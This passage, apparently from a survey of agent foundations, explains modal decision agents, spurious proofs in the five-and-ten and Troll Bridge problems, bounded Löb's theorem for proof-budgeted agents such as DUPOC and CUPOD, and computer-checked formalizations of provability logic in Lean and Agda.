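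Let b mean that the agent takes the $5, and consider the sentence "taking the $5 yields 5, and taking the $10 yields 0". If the agent takes the $5, both halves are true, the second because its "if" part is false. If the agent takes the $10, the second half is false. The sentence is therefore equivalent to b. The only other sentences with x greater than y have x = 10, and they are contradictions, because their first half requires the agent to take the $10 and their second half requires it to take the $5. PA proves a contradiction only if it also proves b, so the agent's equation is

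b ↔ □b.

This is the equation for FairBot against itself. By Löb's theorem PA proves b, and the agent takes the $5.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that the agent's rule amounts to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", and that a proof that you will do something is not a good reason to do it. FairBot gets a good result from a self-fulfilling proof because the proof is about cooperation, whereas this agent's proof is about the worse choice. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious because taking the $10 "yields" nothing only if the agent doesn't take it. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees the prediction fail.

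Modal UDT looks for ways to get $10 first. Suppose it tries taking the $5 before taking the $10, and let b stand for the agent taking the $5. It first tests whether PA proves that taking the $5 yields $10, which is equivalent to □¬b. It then tests whether PA proves that taking the $10 yields $10, which PA always does. The equation is therefore b ↔ □¬b. At level 0 the agent takes the $5, so □¬b is false from level 1 on, and the agent takes the $10.

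The order of the search protects the agent in general. The agent takes the action in the "if" part of the first if–then statement it proves. If PA proves only true statements, the outcome in the "then" part occurs. So if PA proves that some action leads to a certain outcome, the agent gets that outcome or a better one. The flawed agent takes the $5 because of what it proves about the $10, so it never tests that claim by taking the $10.

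Spurious proofs can still exist, but they do no harm. If modal UDT tries the $10 before the $5, PA proves that it takes the $10, so PA also proves that taking the $5 yields $10. By then, the agent has already stopped searching.

Slepnev's 2011 agent instead used an explicit rule called "playing chicken with the universe". If the formal system proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes it immediately. A reliable system therefore never proves that the agent won't take an action. This means there can't be a spurious proof that one-boxing yields $42, for example, because combined with the genuine proof that it yields $1,000,000, it would prove that the agent doesn't one-box. Modal UDT has no such rule, but it behaves similarly at level 1 of the Newcomb table, where it two-boxes because PA proves that it won't.

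Looking for the shortest proofs first is less reliable. Demski and Garrabrant note that this works in the plain five-and-ten problem, where genuine proofs are very short. In a world that is harder to predict, genuine proofs get longer while spurious ones hardly do, so the agent may find a spurious one first.

### When modal UDT does as well as possible

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT can get the best possible outcome in a large class of problems if it searches in a strong enough system. The problem must be provably extensional, meaning that GL proves

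(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where a and b stand for the complete lists of two agents' actions, and P for the list of outcomes. In other words, GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, however they reached their decisions. A problem always meets this condition if its formulas mention the agent's actions only outside boxes.

For every provably extensional problem, there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get in that problem when it searches in PA with φ as an extra axiom. To prove this, let φ list the real outcome of each action. Because the problem is provably extensional, PA with φ proves that each action leads to its listed outcome. The search therefore succeeds by the time it reaches the best outcome any action produces. It can't succeed earlier. PA with φ proves only true statements, so an earlier success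 would give the agent a better outcome than any agent can get.

The extra axiom need not describe the problem. Since φ is a true closed formula, it is true from some level n onward, and PA+n proves it. Searching in PA+n, or in any later system in the series, is therefore enough. We can find how large n has to be by filling in one table for each action, for an agent that always takes that action.

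The theorem doesn't cover a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the second box if and only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. An agent that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000, but an agent that takes the same action gets nothing if PA can't prove that it does. In 2015 Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended Barasz and Herreshoff's Haskell program to modal UDT and ran it on this problem. According to its output, the agent takes its default action. They had proved a different result on a whiteboard, and when they rechecked the proof, they found a mistake.

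The result also depends on the order in which the agent tries its actions:

| Level | Tries one-boxing first | Tries two-boxing first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box | two boxes |
| 1 | two boxes | two boxes |
| 2 | two boxes | one box |
| 3 | one box | one box |
| 4 | default | one box |
| 5 | default | one box |

PA doesn't prove one-boxing in either column, so the second box is empty. The agent that tries two-boxing first takes only the empty box, whatever its default. It could get $1,000 by taking both boxes, but PA can't prove this, because at level 0 the predictor fills the second box. PA can prove that one-boxing yields $0, and modal UDT chooses an action with any proven outcome over an action with none.

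### "Evil" problems

No decision theory is optimal in every provably extensional problem. A LessWrong contributor gave an informal argument for this, and Fallenstein formalized it in modal logic. For any decision theory T, there is an "evil" problem whose outcomes depend on what T does in that same problem. An agent gets the best outcome if its action differs from T's, and the second-best if it matches. T therefore gets the second-best outcome, while some agent that simply takes a fixed action gets the best. The construction isn't circular, because the fixed point theorem provides a formula for T's action. The problem is provably extensional because it mentions the actual agent's action only outside boxes.

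The evil problem for modal UDT with PA shows how this fits with the optimality theorem. Suppose there are two actions, and the agent tries action 1 first:

| Level | Modal UDT with PA | Modal UDT with PA+2 | Outcome for the PA+2 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | action 1 | second-best |
| 1 | action 2 | action 1 | best |
| 2 | action 1 | action 1 | second-best |
| 3 | action 1 | action 2 | best |
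| 4 | action 1 | action 2 | best |

PA+2 proves that the PA version takes action 1, so the PA+2 version takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. But the PA+2 version has its own evil problem, which an agent with a stronger system can win, and the pattern repeats for each stronger system. This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, because in the theorem the system can be chosen to suit the problem, while each evil problem is built for a given system.

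Whether this counts against modal UDT is debatable. One commenter argued that the winning agent merely has the answer to a calculation slightly too hard for the loser, and isn't wiser. Fallenstein pointed out that the result also depends on the comparison. A different agent put in modal UDT's place can do better. But if modal UDT itself had chosen differently, the problem would have computed that choice too, and modal UDT would still have got the second-best outcome.

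### Troll Bridge

In Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), an agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 0. Crossing is worth +10, or −10 if a troll blows up the bridge. The troll does this if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the basic version means that PA is inconsistent. Demski credits all of the results to Sam Eisenstat.

Let c mean that the agent crosses. The condition for +10 is c ∧ ¬□⊥, the condition for 0 is ¬c, and the condition for −10 is c ∧ □⊥. For modal UDT with PA, trying crossing first, the table is:

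| Level | PA proves crossing yields +10 | PA proves staying yields +10 | Choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | cross | −10 |
| 1 | false | true | stay | 0 |
| 2 | false | false | stay | 0 |
| 3 | false | false | stay | 0 |

The agent stays, although PA is consistent and the bridge is safe. It crosses only at level 0, where the troll blows up the bridge. "If the agent crosses, it gets −10" is therefore true at every level, so PA proves it.

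Demski derives the same statement from Löb's theorem. With one step that a commenter filled in, the argument inside PA is:

1. Assume that PA proves "crossing yields −10", and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA also proves a better result for crossing. The two results contradict each other, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. PA then also proves that crossing yields +10, because the "if" part is false. PA can verify that this proof exists and that it makes the agent cross, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
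4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that crossing yields −10.

This version of Troll Bridge is provably extensional, so the optimality theorem applies. Modal UDT with PA+1 proves that the bridge is safe and crosses. The PA version also crosses if it tries staying first, because it then stays at level 0 and no longer crosses at the one level where the bridge is dangerous. A commenter similarly objected that the argument depends on details of the agent's code. Demski replied that such details shouldn't decide whether an agent reasons sensibly, and that the troll can adapt to them. The tables support the second point, since both agents stay if the troll instead blows up the bridge when PA+1 is inconsistent.

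Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, and reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the refusal to cross, since an agent that needs proof can't prove that its own logic is consistent. One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is safe, and so that its logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski agreed that this wasn't obviously wrong, but compared it to the reasoning of a chess player who rejects a strong move because only a bad player would make it, and a bad player would ruin the follow-up. He later conceded that a move that looks bad can be evidence of mistakes to come, but maintained that it can't be if the move looks bad only because of those expected mistakes.

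He considered a version with probabilities more damaging. This agent weighs expected gains and losses, but follows a form of the chicken rule, under which it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for that reason. By a similar argument from Löb's theorem, the agent becomes certain that crossing ends badly, so it refuses even if it would lose only 0.000001 points in the explosion. An agent that learns from experience while also searching for proofs might cross safely for a long time, then find the argument and stop. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which does no logical reasoning, can cross safely if it initially expects crossing to go well.

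The chicken rule therefore blocks the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem but not this one. Demski later suggested that the agent learn from actual crossings what crossing leads to, and let this override its deductions. He argued that an agent that always accepts its deductions can't escape the troll. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he argued that what an agent expects would happen if it took an action should match what it expects given that it takes the action, because otherwise someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. But he still called Troll Bridge "real and concerning", because agents that follow this principle refuse to cross.

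### "If" and "what would happen if"

The table shows what the agent does in Troll Bridge. The disagreement is about whether "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" describes what would happen if the agent crossed. We can't settle this with GL, because its "if–then" is true whenever the "if" part is false.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which modal UDT's search can pick the wrong action when it is applied to another agent. The actions High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the agent always plays Low. PA proves that the agent never plays Med, and therefore that if it plays Med, it gets 3. If the search tries Med first, it picks Med, although High is better. When modal UDT evaluates its own actions, acting on such a proof would make the proof wrong, but here the search doesn't affect what the agent does. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count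 as an agent, and doubt that logical implication is the right way to express what would happen if an agent acted differently.

Adding uncertainty doesn't remove the difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right would mean it was probably damaged and could expect further trouble, so it keeps going left for a reason unrelated to what lies on the right. The agent could sometimes act at random and observe the results, but a random act can have different results from a regular habit. In their example, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't predict it or sees no point in punishing a one-off. If the code makes stealing a regular choice, the interviewer sees this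 and doesn't hire the applicant.

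## Agents with a limited proof budget

FairBot and modal UDT search through proofs of every length, but a real program can't search forever. The simplest rule is to give the agent a proof budget. It checks every text of up to k characters, and if none of them proves the sentence it is looking for, it takes a default action. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, measures proofs in characters rather than lines because even a three-line proof can contain a line too long for a computer to store.

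The notation □ₖφ stands for the arithmetical sentence that φ has a proof of at most k characters. FairBot with a budget of k cooperates if and only if □ₖq is true, where q again means that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Critch and colleagues call this agent DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

### What the budget changes

DUPOC(k) always halts in principle, but its proof search can take too long to finish in practice. Critch and colleagues wrote the search in Python as a loop over all strings of up to k printable characters. Python's set of printable characters has 100 members, so there are already about 10²⁰ strings to search when k = 10.

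The outcome of a match can now depend on the proof budget k. CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof about DefectBot fits into ten characters, while CUPOD(10⁹) defects because the proof is easy and fits within a billion. GL's box means only that a proof exists, whatever its length, so GL represents both agents by the same formula, ¬□¬q, which always gives defection against DefectBot.

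Applying a law of provability can lengthen a proof. A proof of p → q with a characters and a proof of p with b characters give a proof of q with a + b characters plus a constant. If φ has a proof of k characters, the system can prove □ₖφ, but that proof may be longer than k. An argument that applies these laws several times may therefore exceed the budget, even if every step is valid in GL.

A budget also lets PA prove some facts about agents that it cannot prove without one. For any particular k and φ, whether □ₖφ holds is a finite question, which PA can settle by checking all texts of k characters. For each k, PA therefore proves that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot, although it never proves the same of FairBot. The proof no longer requires PA+1, but its length now matters.

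### Löb's theorem with lengths

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for a family of sentences p(k), one for each budget. It requires a proof system that

- can express every computable function;
- can write the number k with about lg k symbols, where lg k is the number of its binary digits;
- allows abbreviations inside proofs;
- has a computable bound e(n) on the number of characters it needs to verify, in a proof of its own, that an n-character proof is correct.

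Critch expected e(n) to be proportional to n in practical theorem provers, and Critch and colleagues assume that it is.

Let f be a computable function such that f(k) eventually exceeds e(c · lg k) for every constant c. Suppose the system proves, for all k at once,

□ₙp(k) → p(k), where n = f(k).

Then there is a threshold above which the system proves p(k) for all k, again in a single proof.

The argument follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of lengths. Choose two intermediate lengths m and h that also grow with k, so that m outgrows every multiple of lg k, h outgrows e(m), and n outgrows h. A version of the diagonal lemma supplies a formula ψ(k) that the system proves equivalent to □ₘψ(k) → p(k). For all large enough k, the system then proves:

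1. □ₘψ(k) → (□ₕ□ₘψ(k) → □ₙp(k)), by joining proofs whose lengths add up to less than n.
2. □ₘψ(k) → □ₕ□ₘψ(k), because h characters are enough to verify a proof of m characters.
3. □ₘψ(k) → p(k), from lines 1 and 2 and the assumption.
4. ψ(k), because line 3 is what ψ(k) is equivalent to.
5. □ₘψ(k), because line 4 has a short proof for each k.
6. p(k), from lines 3 and 5.

The argument treats all budgets together because of line 5. The proof of line 4 contains k only as a variable, so its length is fixed. Substituting a particular number for k adds only about lg k characters, and the resulting proof is shorter than m once k is large. If each budget needed its own proof, those proofs might grow too fast to stay shorter than m.

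For DUPOC, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)" and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate. The system can prove this from the code, so the theorem applies. For each large k, p(k) therefore has a proof of roughly lg k characters plus a constant. This is within the budget of k characters, so both copies find the proof and cooperate.

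Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks to predict the outcome. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% wrongly said that the search would run out of budget and DUPOC would defect. Their usual reason was that the proof would have to contain a proof about a proof, and so on without end. The sentence ψ(k) avoids this regress by referring to itself.

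The two players can be different programs with different budgets. Critch shows that two such agents cooperate if both budgets are large enough and each agent adds to its budget an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. The allowance is needed because a proof about an opponent has to mention that opponent, and if the opponent's budget is a number with a million digits, writing it down takes a million characters.

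A similar result holds for agents that act randomly. Critch and colleagues describe an agent that cooperates with probability r if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least r. With r = 0.9 and a large proof budget, two copies of this agent both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

### Four agents and their matches

Critch and colleagues study two further agents that look for if–then statements. Here p means that the agent itself cooperates:

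| Agent | Name in full | Cooperates if and only if | Against itself, for large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC(k) | defect unless proof of cooperation | □ₖq | both cooperate |
| CUPOD(k) | cooperate unless proof of defection | ¬□ₖ¬q | both defect |
| CIMCIC(k) | cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation | □ₖ(p → q) | both cooperate |
| DIMCID(k) | defect if my cooperation implies defection | ¬□ₖ(p → ¬q) | both defect |

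CUPOD seems kinder than DUPOC, because it never defects against a cooperator, yet it defects against itself, just as its unlimited version does.

The paper lists ten open problems. Three are to determine the outcome of a single match: DUPOC against CUPOD, CUPOD against CIMCIC, and DUPOC against DIMCID. Critch and colleagues could not find a self-fulfilling statement in these matches to which they could apply the bounded Löb theorem. Critch and colleagues also ask for a PrudentBot with a limited proof budget, and for an agent that can handle a third move, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. That agent should aim for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and encroach only if it can prove neither. Its search for mutual defection has to take account of the failure of its search for mutual cooperation, and it isn't clear how to fit this into the theorem.

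*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles several of these problems. It also proves that DIMCID defects against every opponent once k is large enough, which refutes the published answer for DIMCID's match with CooperateBot.

In their proof, d means that DIMCID(k) defects and r means that its opponent does. The agent looks for a proof of ¬d → r, which is equivalent to d ∨ r, so its equation is

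d ↔ □ₖ(d ∨ r).

For large k, a proof of d with at most k/2 symbols can be extended to a proof of d ∨ r within the agent's budget, so if such a proof exists, the agent defects. The bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = k/2 then gives d. The proof never uses r, so the result holds whatever the opponent does. It also follows that DUPOC and DIMCID defect against each other.

However, the required budget depends on the opponent. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence must include the opponent's name. Only finitely many names fit into k symbols. So at any fixed k, DIMCID cooperates with all but finitely many opponents, because it can't state what it would have to prove about them, even though it defects against any given opponent for all large k. For the same reason, DUPOC(k) defects against all but finitely many opponents,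 including most of those that always cooperate.

### Swapping cooperation and defection

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k), DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, as the unlimited agents do. The two agents look like mirror images, and if they were exact mirror images, the proof would be quick. They would make opposite moves, and DUPOC would have to be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector.

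Critch and colleagues explained why this argument has a gap. Exchanging C and D in the agents' code doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. If the proof system encodes C as 0 and D as 1, a proof about cooperation and the matching proof about defection could have different lengths, so only one of them might fit the budget.

Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by constructing a proof system, S, in which the exchange is exact. S extends the language of arithmetic with two constants, c_C and c_D, for the two moves. Its axioms are those of PA, an axiom stating that either c_C is 0 and c_D is 1 or c_C is 1 and c_D is 0, and the same axiom with the two constants exchanged. The axioms do not determine which constant is 0. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

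The argument, which they call transposition, then goes as follows:

1. Take any proof in S and exchange c_C and c_D throughout. The PA axioms contain neither constant, the extra axiom turns into its exchanged version, and the rules of logic treat both constants alike. The result is a proof of the exchanged sentence with the same number of symbols. A sentence therefore has a proof within k symbols exactly if its exchanged version does.
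2. Exchange C and D everywhere in a program, including in the sentence it searches for. This turns DUPOC(k) into CUPOD(k) and CUPOD(k) into DUPOC(k).
3. Make sure that exchanging the constants in a sentence also exchanges the programs it mentions. It wouldn't if sentences referred to programs by ordinary code numbers, since numbers don't contain the constants. In S a program and its mirror image share one number, and the order of c_C and c_D in the program's name determines which of the two it refers to.
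4. Compare any match with its mirror image. Whenever a program searches for a sentence, its mirror image searches for the exchanged sentence with the same budget. By step 1, either both searches succeed or both fail. The moves in the mirrored match are therefore the opposites of the original ones.
5. Apply this to DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k). The mirrored match has the same two players with their places exchanged, so CUPOD's move must be the opposite of DUPOC's.
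6. Rule out the case where DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. DUPOC would have found a proof of a false sentence, and S proves only true ones.

So, for every k, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The theorem is about S, which Duclaux and colleagues built to treat C and D symmetrically, whereas Critch and colleagues left their proof system unspecified. The gap remains for systems that treat C and D differently.

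Both agents take their default action in this match, so both searches fail. The sentence "CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)" is therefore true, but it has no proof of k symbols or fewer, since DUPOC would have found one. It is true only because CUPOD's search fails, and DUPOC cannot prove that failure within its budget.

### The cost of certifying a failed search

S can always prove that a particular search failed by checking every candidate proof, but the proof of failure may need more than k symbols. The program AntiBot(k) is a case where it does. AntiBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

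If S had a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So no such proof exists, and AntiBot defects. S therefore cannot always certify a failed search of budget k within k symbols, because a certificate that short for this search would prove that AntiBot defects.

S can prove the true sentence "AntiBot defects", but not within k symbols. If the proof budget were unlimited, this would be Gödel's sentence, which PA can't prove.

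For AntiBot and CUPOD, the certificate is known not to fit within the budget. In other matches, whether it fits is unknown. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with CupodTrollBot(k), which searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly that of CUPOD(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC(k), the statement it tries to prove is false, so its search fails and it cooperates for every k. To cooperate in return, DUPOC(k) has to prove within k symbols that a search with the same budget fails. Both cooperate if such a proof exists; otherwise, DUPOC(k) defects while CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates.

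Without budgets, the match is easy to analyze. PA can prove that FairBot's code isn't CUPOD's, so the troll would find the proof it searches for only if PA were inconsistent. The troll's formula against FairBot is therefore ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. PA can't prove this, so FairBot defects.

With a limited proof budget, the question is about a weaker statement. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S proves Con(n) for each particular n. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that, for a theory of this kind, a proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0, and asked whether polynomially many are enough. Pavel Pudlák later proved that they are for a wide class of theories, and *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives both bounds for PA. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) also mentions a stronger lower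 bound, on the order of n/(log n)², for proof systems with a particular rule for naming objects.

These bounds don't settle whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols, a question Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem. If DUPOC(k) finds a proof that the troll cooperates, adding a few lines gives a proof of Con(n) for some n slightly below k, and the whole proof is only slightly longer than k. Showing that the two agents cooperate for large k would therefore solve the problem. If Con(n) has no proof that short, DUPOC defects.

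Proofs of self-fulfilling cooperation are short by comparison because one general proof covers all budgets, and substituting a particular k adds only about lg k characters. Consistency has no such general proof, because a proof in S of "Con(n) for all n" would be a proof by S of its own consistency. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) uses this observation to prove Gödel's theorem. If a theory proved its own consistency, each Con(n) would have a proof of about lg n symbols, contradicting Friedman's lower bound.

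CUPOD against CIMCIC is open for the same reason. Duclaux and colleagues reduce it to two questions about whether a proof fits the budget:

- If CIMCIC(k) can prove that its own cooperation implies CUPOD's, both cooperate.
- If it can't, but CUPOD(k) can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
- If neither proof fits, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

These are the three outcomes that Critch and colleagues could not rule out. A positive answer to either question would again give a proof of Con(n) in about n symbols.

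In GL, CIMCIC is equivalent to FairBot. With limited proof budgets, CIMCIC and DUPOC, the bounded version of FairBot, behave differently enough that the outcome against CUPOD is known for DUPOC but not for CIMCIC. The transposition argument doesn't help with CIMCIC's match because CUPOD is the mirror image of DUPOC, not of CIMCIC.

The case of unequal budgets is easier. The troll's search with budget k is a fixed finite calculation, so a DUPOC with a large enough budget can prove that the search fails, and then both agents cooperate. If Pudlák's upper bound carries over to S's way of counting symbols, a budget polynomial in k is enough.

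### PrudentBot on a budget

Unlimited PrudentBot runs its second search in PA+1 so that it can prove that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. The version that Duclaux and colleagues define runs both searches in S with the same budget k. Its matches come out as follows for large k, with PrudentBot's move first:

| Opponent | If the certificate of failure doesn't fit | If it fits |
|---|---|---|
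| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| DUPOC(k) | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC(k) | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot(k) | D, D | C, C |
| CUPOD(k) | D, C | D, D |

Duclaux and colleagues count this as a positive answer to whether PrudentBot has a version with a budget. The answer is weak, because every case of mutual cooperation in the table depends on the bounded consistency problem. If certificates don't fit in the budget, this agent behaves like the unlimited PrudentBot that uses PA for both searches, and defects against itself and FairBot.

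An agent with a limited proof budget can still use a stronger system than S. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget", which is true in their framework because every program there searches in S. Let S+1 be S plus the axiom that S is consistent. S+1 has a single proof that, for every k, DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot. If DUPOC's search succeeded, S would prove both that DefectBot cooperates and that it defects, which contradicts the axiom. This proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about lg k symbols.

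A PrudentBot that runs its second search in S+1, with the same budget k, therefore finds the proof it needs once k is large enough. S can prove that this search will succeed, so cooperation depends only on the first search. The bounded Löb theorem then gives mutual cooperation with DUPOC(k), just as Löb's theorem does for the unlimited agents. The same argument works for two copies of this PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues had suspected that existing methods might be enough to design such an agent.

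A larger budget is a much worse substitute for a stronger system when the opponent's search also uses a stronger system. PA can prove, for each n, that PA+1 has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols. But *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports a conjecture by Pudlák that, for theories like PA, such proofs are longer than any polynomial in n. An agent that searches only in PA might then need an enormous budget to prove that a modest search in PA+1 fails. The conjecture will be hard to prove because, as Pudlák points out, results of this kind would imply P ≠ NP.

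### How large k has to be

Some of these results hold at every budget. DUPOC defects against DefectBot and CUPOD for every k, because a search for a false sentence fails at any length and the transposition argument preserves length exactly. Results that require a search to *succeed* hold only for large k, and the theorems don't specify how large, even for DUPOC against CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues use Gödel's completeness theorem to prove that these two agents cooperate. That theorem guarantees that a sentence true in every model of the axioms has a proof, but it gives no bound on the proof's length.

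For DUPOC against itself, the threshold depends partly on e(n), the number of symbols needed to verify a proof of length n inside the system S. Duclaux and colleagues prove that e(n) is at most a polynomial of degree 16, where Critch and colleagues had assumed that it was proportional to n. The weaker bound is enough for the theorem, because the argument only requires verifying proofs much shorter than k, but it is of little use for estimating how large k must be. If verification took n¹⁶ symbols, the argument would need k to exceed (lg k)¹⁶. Even ignoring the symbols needed for other steps, this holds for all larger k only from about k = 2¹⁰⁹, or roughly 10³³, though verification may take far fewer than n¹⁶ symbols.

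Levine poses as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of P needs, given a k-symbol proof of □P → P. The existing argument shows that a large enough proof budget exists, and a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants, for one standard proof system, would show how large a budget suffices. Levine would first use the bound to find an explicit threshold for two copies of DUPOC. Critch and colleagues ask for a version of GL that tracks the length of every proof, and for an extension of Barasz and Herreshoff's Haskell program that reports the budget each agent needs.

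A search can be short even when k is large. The bounded Löb theorem guarantees only that a short enough proof exists, so the agent can try candidate proofs in any order. Critch and colleagues note that if both copies of DUPOC try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. An agent that defaults to defection needs its full budget only when there is no proof of cooperation within that budget.

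Levine suggests first programming a bounded search in a weak proof system for two specific agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for a family of agents would show whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of their descriptions.

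## Proof assistants and language models as provers

A decision procedure settles a match between two modal agents by computing a table whose last row gives the answer. The procedure halts on every input, but it doesn't produce a proof, so anyone who relies on Barasz and Herreshoff's Haskell program has to trust that the program has no bugs.

With a proof assistant, a person or a program searches for a proof and writes it in a formal language, and a checker confirms that every step follows the rules. The search can fail, and in general it may never end. But a proof that passes the check is correct no matter who wrote it, so only the checker has to be reliable. In the proof assistant Lean, the checker is a small program called the kernel. Lean's users can write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet, and they call a development without such gaps sorry-free. In the HOL Light provers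 for GL, the search always halts, and every success yields a checked theorem.

No such procedure is known for agents with proof budgets. GL can't express proof length, so the table can't be used to compute their matches. Running the agents doesn't work either, because the searches take far too long and most of the results concern every k above some threshold. Duclaux and colleagues therefore establish each outcome by proving what the programs do. They chose Lean partly because most AI systems that write formal proofs already target it. Such a system can submit a proof and use the checker's error messages to revise it.

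### Provability logic in Lean

Proving theorems in Lean about agents that search for proofs requires definitions of PA, its proofs and the box. The library *Foundation*, developed mainly by Shogo Saitou of Tohoku University and Mashu Noguchi of Kobe University, provides them. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, report sorry-free proofs of both incompleteness theorems, finished in September 2024, and of Solovay's completeness theorem for GL, finished in April 2025.

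Computer-checked proofs of Gödel's theorems go back to 1986, but Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier version that stays within arithmetic throughout. One earlier development takes as axioms several facts needed for the second theorem, and another proves that theorem for a theory of finite sets. Saitou and Noguchi also found no earlier mechanization of Solovay's theorem, which connects GL to arithmetic. The HOL Light provers cover the modal side of GL, the match between its theorems and the formulas true in finite loop-free models.

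The hard part of proving Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is showing that a theory can itself prove Löb's three facts about provability. Doing this directly would mean constructing formal proofs about formal proofs inside Lean, which Saitou and Noguchi describe as working in a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system, and call hardly practical. They instead use Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any sentence true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. They reason about an arbitrary model with Lean's ordinary mathematics and conclude that the formal proof exists, without writing it down.

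Their base theory is IΣ₁, which is weaker than PA because it allows induction only for statements of the form "some number passes this test", where a computer can carry out the test. In this theory they have to represent formulas and proofs as numbers. They let a number stand for the set of positions at which its binary digits are 1. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so it stands for {0, 2, 3}. Describing binary digits requires powers of two, but the language has only addition and multiplication, so they first had to define exponentiation and prove its basic properties in a still weaker theory.

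The library keeps this coding separate from the reasoning about provability. One part assumes only that some formula B satisfies Löb's three conditions and that self-referring sentences exist. From these assumptions it proves Löb's theorem in Lean, in the form "if `T ⊢ B σ → σ`, then `T ⊢ σ`". Another part constructs the ordinary provability formula and proves that it meets the three conditions. Anyone who wants to apply Löb's theorem to an agent can therefore use the result without working with the coding.

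Besides these theorems, Foundation now contains Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, the undecidability of first-order logic, completeness theorems for several provability logics, and a classification of provability logics. Provability logic also has its own package, FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic*, which was at version 0.1.0 after an update on July 30, 2026. Both libraries are still changing, so Saitou and Noguchi tie their paper to fixed versions, and Duclaux and colleagues build on a fixed snapshot of Foundation.

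Saitou and Noguchi state that their code contained nothing generated by AI before the proof of each of the three main theorems was complete, and they identify the versions in which readers can verify this. Some later proofs in modal and provability logic used AI assistance.

By 2026, language models could write whole developments of this kind. *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) describes a proof of the theorem in another proof assistant, Agda, for a system of arithmetic due to Alonzo Church. Anthropic's model Claude wrote about 50,000 lines of Agda with no unproved assumptions. Coquand wrote none of the code but guided the model in conversation, and the proof follows an outline in lecture notes from 1963.

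Coquand's *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) followed a week later. Claude reused the framework to formalize Gregory Chaitin's proof of the first incompleteness theorem, which concerns the length of the shortest program that produces a given number. It then formalized a proof of the second theorem modelled on the paradox of the surprise examination. Chaitin's argument requires programs to be written as data, so Claude represented them as strings over a three-symbol alphabet and built a parser for them on its own.

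### From modal agents to 45 matches

A. M. Berns's *Formalized Agent Foundations* (2026) is a Lean library whose ModalAgents part covers the agents of the 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues. Duclaux and colleagues, who consulted it in September 2026, describe it as the closest earlier work to their own. Its agents search for proofs without limit, as in the 2014 paper, so it has no measure of proof length. It also has no evaluator (a formal definition of what a program does when it runs).

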